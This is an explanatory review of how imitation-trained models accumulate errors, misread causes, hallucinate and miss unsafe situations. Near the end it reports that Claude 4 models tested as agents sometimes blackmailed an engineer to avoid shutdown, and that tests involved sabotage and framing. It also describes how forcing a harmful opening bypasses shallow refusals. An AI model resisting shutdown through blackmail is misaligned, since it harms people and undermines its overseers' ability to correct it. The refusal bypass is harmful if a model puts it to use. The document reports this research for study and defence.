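Sinha and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with an easy task that needs little planning or knowledge. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 88 after the first word and 57 after the second.

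An update counted as correct if it followed from the model's previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't count again at every later turn.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best Qwen3 or Gemma 3 model in this test, which had 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell during the conversation, so LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error rate, underestimated the errors here.

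A model's accuracy might fall during a long conversation because of the length itself or because of the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the conversation stayed the same length.

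Larger models handled long tasks much better. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers in their history were correct, but wrong answers in the history still reduced their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from next-token prediction. After a long record of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at continuing patterns. The same tendency could lead a model to repeat misconduct in its record.

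Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Writing out the steps wasn't enough by itself, since Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse after wrong answers.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment can't separate. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get answers right rather than to continue the text. Or the software may help by deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model works out each turn afresh. The first explanation, if correct, supports the lesson from robotics, because reinforcement learning trains a model in states it reached itself. But the second may be enough, since deleting older turns also helped models that didn't reason.

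The running sum is an artificial task, and real agents have more ways to go wrong and to recover. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because deciding whether an earlier mistake caused a later one is subjective in such tasks.

### A mistake that persists without multiplying

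A wrong value can stay in a model's work without making new errors more likely. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model process 400 records one at a time, without reasoning first. For each record it wrote a running count and the sum of two numbers, or flagged the record if its code had come up before. In 20 undisturbed runs, the count was never wrong.

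Around step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's latest answer. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number, and the count was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, those later updates would all be correct, because each count was one more than the last. The instructions also asked the model to keep counting from its previous answer, so carrying on from the wrong number isn't necessarily bad reasoning. When a reminder of the true count preceded every message, the model returned to the true count within two steps.

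Irrelevant text could cause the first mistake. With a block of it before each message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs that had no planted error. In a later test over 200 steps, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when the true count was shown next to each message. A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable. The count never became correct again in 5 of 15 runs, and it recovered for at least five steps and then stayed correct to the end in only 4.

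Sinha and colleagues' correct histories are still the better evidence on how much harm comes from length and how much from mistakes, because Serval didn't combine planted errors and added text in one experiment with histories of equal length. Serval's results, from one small model and one task, show how a single mistake can last when nothing in the context contradicts it.

### Wrong turns in conversation

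In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied a more common situation, in which a user explains a request bit by bit. They split 600 instructions into pieces and had another language model play the user. One instruction was to work out how long it takes to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour if 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers over several turns.

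Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance was 39% lower on average when an instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived all at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording explains little of the drop. The models' best attempts got only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on that answer when new information came in.

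Reasoning didn't help in these conversations, where OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models. Laban and Hayashi suspect that the reasoning models' longer responses contained more unsupported assumptions. In the running-sum task, the model could ignore its earlier answers because each turn gave it everything it needed, but in these conversations it had to separate what the user had said from its own guesses.

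The 39% reflects both the harm from earlier wrong answers and the difficulty of answering before all the information is available. In a smaller test, the user repeated all the information in a final message, which comes closer to separating the two effects.

| Share of possible score on four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84% | 91% |
| One piece per turn | 50% | 59% |
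| One piece per turn, then all pieces again | 67% | 77% |

In the first and last rows, the model has all the information when it gives its final answer, but in the last row it also has the earlier conversation. The two models scored 18 and 14 percentage points lower with that conversation. Some of this drop could come from the extra length rather than the errors, since nobody ran the same test with a correct conversation.

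Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misread what the user wants rather than lack ability, and that a method aimed at this problem recovers much of the lost performance. If so, better conversations could prevent many of the errors, but it would still matter whether a model can recover from the rest.

### What long tasks imply about errors and recovery

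Agents in late 2026 complete tasks that they would almost always fail if LeCun's formula held with ε at 1%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to agents. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the leading measured models probably had 50% time horizons of 16 hours or more and 80% time horizons of 3 to 4 hours.

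If 1% of tokens contained an unrecoverable error, an agent would fail half its tasks within 69 tokens. To succeed half the time on a 16-hour task in which it writes 100,000 tokens, it could make only about seven unrecoverable errors per million tokens. Either it makes very few mistakes or it repairs nearly all of them, and we can't tell which from its time horizon. Repair seems likely to matter in programming, where error messages and failed tests reveal many mistakes. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once they know where it is.

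The horizon estimates are rough. METR (2026) notes that its test has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed. But even a horizon ten times shorter would be far longer than 69 tokens.

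Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. One would expect this gap if models need feedback to recover from errors, but it could also arise because reinforcement learning is easier to apply to tasks that a program can check.

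The shape of the success curve might indicate whether mistakes lead to more mistakes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, observed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fits METR's early data well. Each agent would then have a half-life, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, somewhat more than the 3 to 4 hours that Metavert reports. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the chance of failure per minute falls as a task goes on, whereas self-conditioning would make it rise.

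Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these curves can't support that conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 20%. The agent then completes 51% of 10-hour tasks and 41% of 20-hour tasks. The second ten hours seem much safer than the first only because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks.

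Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's risk of failure rises as it works. If the risk per hour is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk rises during a task, success at the two-hour task is less likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found signs of rising risk for all five frontier models on the original set of tasks. On the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. Zhao notes that the apparent rise could instead mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. The data only weakly suggest that the risk rises during a task, and they don't show that it falls.

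### Testing a particular model

Developers can test whether a model's errors lead to more errors by comparing its accuracy after its own earlier outputs with its accuracy after a correct history of the same length.

1. Pick a task with many steps that a program can check, and let the model work through it, for example for 200 steps.
2. Copy each history and correct the wrong answers in the copy, leaving the format and length unchanged. If later answers depend on a corrected one, update those too.
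3. At steps 10, 50, 100 and 200, have the model take the next step from both versions.
4. Score that step by whether it follows from the previous answer, and separately by whether the result is actually right.

The drop in accuracy from step 10 to step 200 in the corrected histories measures the harm from length, and the gap between the two versions at the same step measures the harm from the model's own mistakes. If the gap widens with length, mistakes are accumulating. The two scores in line 4 show whether the model is making new errors or only carrying an old one forward, as with the count in Serval's experiment. To measure recovery, an experimenter can plant one error in a correct history and count the steps until the result is right again.

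The comparison should use the same problems for both versions, because a history with many mistakes often comes from a hard problem. It also needs a fairly large sample. Without pairing, reliably telling 90% accuracy from 85% takes about 700 histories of each kind. With reasoning models, correcting only the answer makes it contradict the reasoning above it, which the model wouldn't normally encounter.

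In tests of agents, the files and other outside conditions have to match too. To measure the harm from the drift that Lauffer and colleagues measured, a developer could start with a coding agent that has searched for a bug for 29 turns without changing any code. The developer could then give a second copy of the agent the same files and an equally long record of sensible searching. If the second copy finds the bug more often, the record of failure does harm even when the agent's actions have damaged nothing.

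## What demonstrations leave out: hidden information and mistaken causes

Covariate shift explains why a cloned policy can fail in states the expert never visited. A policy can also fail in ordinary states, because a recording shows what the expert did but not why. The learner may attribute the expert's actions to the wrong part of what it observes, or the expert may have acted on information the learner can't observe. More demonstrations of the same kind don't necessarily help with either problem.

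### The light on the dashboard

The standard example comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). A camera in a car films the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on in almost every frame where the driver is braking, so a network can match the driver very well by braking whenever the light is on. When the network drives alone, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until something applies the brake. The same network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the view of the pedestrian instead, and it drives better despite having less information.

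*Causal confusion* means a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. The policy fails when its own actions break that connection, as they do with the brake light.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues gave a policy one extra input, the expert's previous action, in five simulated tasks, including three Atari games. In the games, this input appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. A second policy, with the same design and demonstrations, got the ordinary screen or random noise instead. The policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings more accurately but scored lower when it played.

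A similar result came from a more realistic setting. Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's recent positions.

| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

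A developer who chose between these networks by their held-out score would have picked the worse driver.

### Searching for the real cause

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to try out different guesses about what the expert was responding to.

1. Describe the input as a list of separate variables. For game screens, another network compresses each image into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train one policy on the demonstrations while hiding a random subset of the variables each time, so that it can act on any subset.
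3. Test different subsets. Either let the policy act and record its total reward, or ask the expert what to do in the states where the subsets disagree most.
4. Estimate from the results how much each variable helps or hurts, and keep the best subset.

In the car example, a policy that can see the light and one that can't will disagree when a pedestrian steps out and the light is off. The expert's answer in that state shows which policy is right. Thirty variables have about a billion subsets, but the method scores each variable separately instead of testing every subset, so it needs far fewer trials.

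On the two tasks without images, the policy performed nearly as well after a few tens of trials with rewards as one that had never had the misleading input. When the method queried the expert instead, it beat DAgger, which needed hundreds of labels to catch up on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On the Atari games, however, only the trials with rewards worked. The method also depends on a clean list of variables, and scrambling them together lowered its performance in one task.

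Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, present a method that works without asking an expert questions or using rewards. The experimenter chooses the states in which the machine starts, which helps to identify the variables that the policy can safely ignore. They applied the method to two simple control problems, so it isn't clear how well it would work on inputs like camera images.

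### Policies that repeat themselves

In many tasks the misleading variable is the expert's previous action. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 99 steps and pulling away at the hundredth. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once in this recording, but a car it controls never pulls away. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the *copycat problem*. It can arise even when the previous action isn't an input, because the policy can infer that action from two consecutive camera frames.

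The experiment used six simulated robots whose policies received the positions of the joints but not their speeds. A separate network predicted each action from the previous nine. On every robot, it predicted the cloned policies' actions more accurately than the expert's, and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, its error was eight times lower. The policies whose actions were most predictable also tended to earn the least reward. Some cloned policies for a running robot never started to run.

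Wen and colleagues propose a solution that needs only the recordings. While the policy trains, a second network learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its observations, and the policy learns to make this prediction harder. The second network also receives the current action, so the policy loses only the information about the past that it doesn't need to choose that action.

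| Reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one frame | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning, two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Two frames, previous action filtered out | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 expert queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

With enough queries, DAgger did best on all three robots, so correcting the learner on its own behaviour reduces copying. Filtering takes much less effort and often works nearly as well, though Wen and colleagues report that it has not yet significantly improved results on images.

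History isn't always harmful. In the table, two frames beat one on all three robots, and Zeng and colleagues' robots also did better with a longer memory. A policy that sees more can perform better overall even if it relies too much on its own past.

### Whether this is just covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues object that these experiments don't pose a causal problem. In statistics, a *confounder* is something that influences both the apparent cause and the effect, and it creates a problem only if nobody recorded it. In the driving example, the pedestrian appears in the image, so with unlimited recordings of every combination of pedestrian and light, ordinary cloning would learn what the driver responds to.

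Recordings do contain the informative combination, a pedestrian ahead and the light off, but rarely. If each stop lasts 30 frames, the light is off only in the first, when the driver has just seen the pedestrian. Getting this frame wrong lowers a network's test score very little. When the network drives alone and meets a pedestrian, the light is off, and it stays off because the network doesn't brake. The network's errors are therefore concentrated in a state that is rare when the expert drives and common when the network does. This difference in how often states occur is called covariate shift.

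Spencer and colleagues also repeated some earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including ones by de Haan and colleagues, and found that it did reasonably well with better optimisation and different kinds of network. They suggest using a simulator to find which states the learner reaches, then giving more weight to the recordings of those states, which would make the first frame of each stop count for much more.

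Both sides agree about how the policy behaves and mostly disagree about what to do next. Training on more varied data may be a way to tell the two problems apart. Enough of it will fix the policy if the input contains everything the expert responded to. If something is missing, the policy will keep failing however much data it gets, and Spencer and colleagues accept that this would be a true case of confounding.

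### Experts who know something the learner can't see

Conversations often depend on information that isn't in the transcript. Stanford's slides give the example of a person who answers "how are you?" by asking about last weekend's basketball game. A model trained on this exchange has no information about the game, so it can't infer why that was a good reply. The slides suggest either giving the learner more context or collecting demonstrations from experts who have no more information than the learner.

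Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, showed that missing information also makes a model overconfident when it predicts what the expert would do next and then acts on its own prediction. Suppose there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and the expert knows which is which. In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A learner that doesn't know where the prize is can only choose at random. But in its training data the opened box always contained the prize, so after choosing a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the true probability is one half.

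With repeated choices, the learner can become more confident in a mistake each time it fails. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. After playing machine a and seeing result o, a learner that treats its own choice like an expert's has the belief

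P(machine θ is best | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is evidence when an expert chose the machine, because experts prefer the best one. When the learner chose the machine itself, that factor must be removed, because the choice didn't depend on which machine is best. The table shows the learner's belief that machine 3 is the best, which started at 20%, after it has played machine 3 once.

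| | Machine 3 pays out | Machine 3 doesn't pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Learner treats its choice as evidence | 82% | 33% |
| Learner ignores its choice and uses only the result | 43% | 8% |

A loss on machine 3 should lower the learner's belief in that machine, but the mistaken learner's belief rises from 20% to 33%. Each further loss doubles the odds the mistaken learner gives machine 3 over any other machine. In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, the mistaken learner settled on a wrong machine. When the learner used only the results, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

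Unlimited recordings wouldn't solve this, even for a learner that could represent the expert perfectly. Instead, the learner has to make its own choices in training while an expert who knows the best machine names it each time. The learner finds that its own choices are unrelated to the right answers, so it learns to ignore its own choices. DAgger uses the same procedure for a different reason. Its advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas here the expert's labels remain necessary.

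The argument also applies to text because people usually have some reason to believe what they write. Suppose a model trains on messages from support staff who can see each customer's account. Without access to the account, the model may write "your payment failed on Tuesday" because staff often write such things. Staff wrote those sentences after checking the account, so the model will continue its answer as if the statement were true.

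This might partly explain why the models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment relied on their own early guesses. But the experiment didn't test this, and Ortega and colleagues' language example, a restaurant chatbot that keeps insisting on cheeseburgers, is imaginary. They expect the effect to be small when the conversation reveals the missing information.

On-policy distillation doesn't guarantee the right kind of correction. If the teacher model can't see the account either and reads the student's sentence as ordinary text, it may also take the failed payment as a fact. In Song and Zheng's example, a teacher misled by what it read came to prefer the student's wrong answer. A teacher with access to the account could check whether the payment had failed.

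### Facts the model doesn't know

In an April 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument about *hallucination*, a model's tendency to state false things as facts. The expert here is the person writing example answers, who may know or look up facts the model never learned. His example, as reported by The Decoder, was a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model learned the title in pretraining, the example answer "Solo" trains it to report what it knows, but otherwise it trains the model to name a film without knowing which one is right.

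Goldberg (2023) restated the argument and pointed out that the harm comes from generalisation. A model that only memorises the title learns one more fact, but a model that generalises from many such examples learns to make things up. The problem also arises when developers train a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model learns to make up answers when it lacks the larger model's information, and it may learn to say "I don't know" to questions that it could answer but the larger model couldn't.

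*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that such copies picked up a stronger model's style more than its ability. This fits Schulman's prediction that copies would sound as if they knew the answer. It could also happen because the student is too small to represent its teacher, as in the case Zhang and colleagues analysed.

### Testing the argument

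In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how new facts affect a model by first measuring what it already knew. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, and they counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

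The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions was highest, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model hadn't learned most of them yet. After 50 passes it had learned them all and had got worse at other questions. For a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on the facts it had originally known best fell from 96% at the early stop to 56%. The model also got worse at types of question that weren't in the training data.

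Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results as shares of all test questions, for a training set in which half the facts were unknown.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, early stop | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| True answer, 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stop | 36% | 22% | 41% |
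| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

When training stopped early, the new labels removed about three fifths of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of right answers by 7 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the drop in accuracy with newer and smaller models. They then tested Schulman's explanation. They taught a model up to a million invented facts that assigned made-up places to real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the model were only learning to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should do similar harm.

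Teaching the model a million facts about invented places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, and by at most 4 when they had codes instead. With 10,000 facts, names that were partly code caused an intermediate drop, and accuracy fell further when the model's internal representations of the invented places were more similar to those of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite similar old ones, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model forget that Milan is in Italy.

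This is good evidence about why models forget, but it only partly answers Schulman. Kaplan and colleagues count a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, but Schulman also worried about questions it never could answer. The model might also have learned to guess only about things with strange codes for names, and questions about Milan wouldn't reveal that. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues that supports Schulman: a fine-tuned model's responses to questions it can't answer resemble the responses it was trained to give to such questions.

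The "I don't know" experiment fits both explanations because it stops training the model to guess and also removes the new facts that could overwrite old ones.

If forgetting is the problem, developers can prevent most of it without changing the answers. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model briefly on facts it knew and kept a frozen copy. They then taught it new facts while penalizing changes that moved its probabilities away from the copy's. Another option was to train only the attention layers, which combine information from different words.

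| Training | New facts learned | Known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 96% |
| Known and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| With the frozen copy | At least 93% | 91% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |

Both methods also reduced forgetting on a general set of instructions. The paper calls the frozen-copy method self-distillation, but it isn't on-policy distillation, because the model trains on fixed text and never on its own answers.

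### Which failures correction repairs

The results so far suggest that correcting the learner's own behaviour works when the learner has access to the information it needs but has relied on the wrong cue. When that information is hidden from the learner, success depends heavily on who does the correcting.

| Failure | Does correction on the learner's own actions help? | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
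| Mistaking a symptom for a cause | Yes, but it may take many labels | Hide the misleading input or reweight the data |
| Repeating the previous action | Yes, with enough labels | Filter out the previous action |
| Treating its own guesses as evidence | Only if the corrector knows the facts or recognises the guesses | Give the learner the missing information |
| Making up facts it doesn't know | Not reliably, and it may discourage honest answers | Examples of "I don't know", then scores for accuracy |
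| Forgetting facts it knew | Not tested in these experiments | Leave out new facts or stay close to the earlier model |

The judgement about made-up facts follows from how on-policy distillation scores a student. Suppose the student can't recall the Han Solo title, and gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.2 and some wrong title 0.1. The teacher can recall the right title, so it gives each of these responses 0.001. The honest response scores log(0.001/0.2) = −5.3 and the false one scores log(0.001/0.1) = −4.6. Training pushes the student away from both and towards a title it can't recall. A teacher that can recall about as much as the student would do less harm.

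Schulman proposed demonstrating uncertainty first, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express it. The demonstrations matter because, as Goldberg notes, a trainer can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if it never does. The scoring matters too. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that post-training encourages hallucination in this way. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, guessing helps only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

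The scores also need to come from checking the facts. Schulman warned that human raters reward what sounds convincing, and a reward model trained on their preferences can be causally confused as well. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which this happened on three robot tasks, even when the reward model was trained on many comparisons.

Whether "I don't know" is the right label for a question depends on the model, so developers can't share a standard set of examples. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 answers from their model to label each question. Some of those labels would be wrong for another model, and training on them would teach it to withhold things it knows.

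## Safe behaviour in situations nobody demonstrated

People mostly demonstrate ordinary situations, so recordings of good behaviour contain few dangerous ones. Recorded drives include few near-collisions, and example answers include few replies that have already begun to go wrong. A policy trained on these demonstrations can therefore behave safely in situations like those demonstrated but badly in slightly different ones.

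### Driving close to a collision

Lu, Fu and colleagues at the self-driving car company Waymo measured this in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. They trained a classifier to find the hardest segments by predicting where Waymo's existing planning software would crash or nearly crash in simulation.

They compared plain cloning with three other methods. MGAIL also imitates people, but it practises in a simulator and so experiences the results of its own mistakes. Another policy learned by reinforcement learning alone, and the last one, BC-SAC, combined reinforcement learning with cloning. Leaving out a discount for later rewards, BC-SAC maximises

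E[Σ R(s, a)] + λ E[log π(a | s)].

The first average is over the policy's own drives, the second is over the recordings, and λ sets the balance between them. The reward R only penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. Both terms guide the policy in familiar traffic, but in states the recordings don't cover, the policy relies mainly on the reward.

The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road at any point in a segment.

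| Method | Failures on the hardest 1% | Failures on ordinary test segments | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than cloning. On ordinary segments it did no better than MGAIL, so the reward helped most where demonstrations were scarce. Lu and colleagues suspect that MGAIL tolerates small collisions because a drive that clips another car can otherwise look human.

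The choice of training data mattered too. A policy cloned from all the data failed on 9.7% of the hardest segments, compared with 5.8% for one cloned from only the hardest tenth. Using only the hardest hundredth raised the failure rate to 7.7%, presumably because too little data remained.

BC-SAC also made slower progress, although adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe. All the tests were in simulation, where the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react. In 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures that Lu and colleagues examined, the car had departed from the recorded drive and one of these vehicles hit it, whereas a real driver might have braked.

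### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that this training mainly changed how replies begin in Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models. The researchers compared the models' next-token probabilities on harmful replies before and after safety training. The difference, measured by KL divergence, was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

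Starting a reply with a refusal is often enough to keep the rest of it harmless. Without safety training, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave harmful replies to 69% of 330 test requests. Starting its replies with a short refusal phrase reduced the share to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned in pretraining that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help.

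Safety training can therefore take a shortcut, because the probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(its first token) × P(the rest | its first token).

Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful reply's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The full reply then has a probability of only 0.0009, but if the first token appears anyway, by chance or because someone arranged it, the rest follows nine times out of ten.

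Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Preference training scores the model's own replies, but a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening, so it isn't trained in what to do after one. DAgger would have the same problem, since it collects labels only in states that the learner reaches. If a driving policy never leaves its lane in training, for example, it gets no labels showing how to return. A chatbot's users can deliberately make it start with a bad opening, even if it would almost never produce one by itself.

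To fix this, the researchers wrote the missing examples. Each example began with a harmful request and ended with a refusal. Half the time, the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful reply came between the two. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 of these examples, mixed with ordinary requests and the model's earlier answers to them. The table shows how often the model continued harmfully after a harmful start.

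| Harmful text already in the reply | Original chat model | After training on recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42% | 3% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 3% |
| 20 tokens | 56% | 3% |
| 40 tokens | 57% | 5% |

The model lost little usefulness. Its answers to ordinary requests beat a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. It also became more resistant to two other kinds of attack, though one of them still succeeded in almost a fifth of attempts.

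This is the same idea as side cameras and noise injection, which also teach a learner to recover from states that a good demonstrator would avoid. It is easier to apply to refusals because the right response is nearly the same wherever the bad reply breaks off, whereas ALVINN's software had to calculate a new steering arc for every shifted image. An agent that has already sent a harmful email would need to do something more specific than refuse. The test was also close to the training, because its bad openings were well within the range of lengths the model had trained on.

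Two later papers examined what happens further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a version that presents the examples in stages, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with staged training. Ordinary training therefore has some effect deep in a reply, but other methods can have a much stronger one without hand-built recoveries.

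*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless text more clearly as a reply gets longer. This difference is hard to detect in the tokens the model is writing but becomes clear if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So a model that continues a harmful reply may already have the information it needs to stop.

### From chats to agents

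Safety training can also miss a whole kind of work. Most of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When Anthropic tested these models as agents in fictional companies, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that this gap in the training data was largely responsible. They think that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

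Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, more demonstrations. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal unethically, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to do so. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts and tested it on similar scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount | Misconduct in the tests |
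|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Examples of declining | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Examples of declining, with reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The drop from 22% to 15% is surprisingly small. The training situations closely resembled the tests and the demonstrated action was always acceptable, so covariate shift doesn't obviously explain it. Examples that included reasons worked much better. The researchers produced them by giving the model extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules while it wrote its answers, then removing those instructions before training.

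De Haan and colleagues' brake light example may apply to language models too, because a recorded action is compatible with many rules. An AI that declines to sabotage a competitor might be following a rule about honesty or one that covers only competitors. Unlike a recording of a drive, a text can include the demonstrator's reason, which the model then also has to learn to predict. However, the reasons a model writes don't always match what causes its behaviour.

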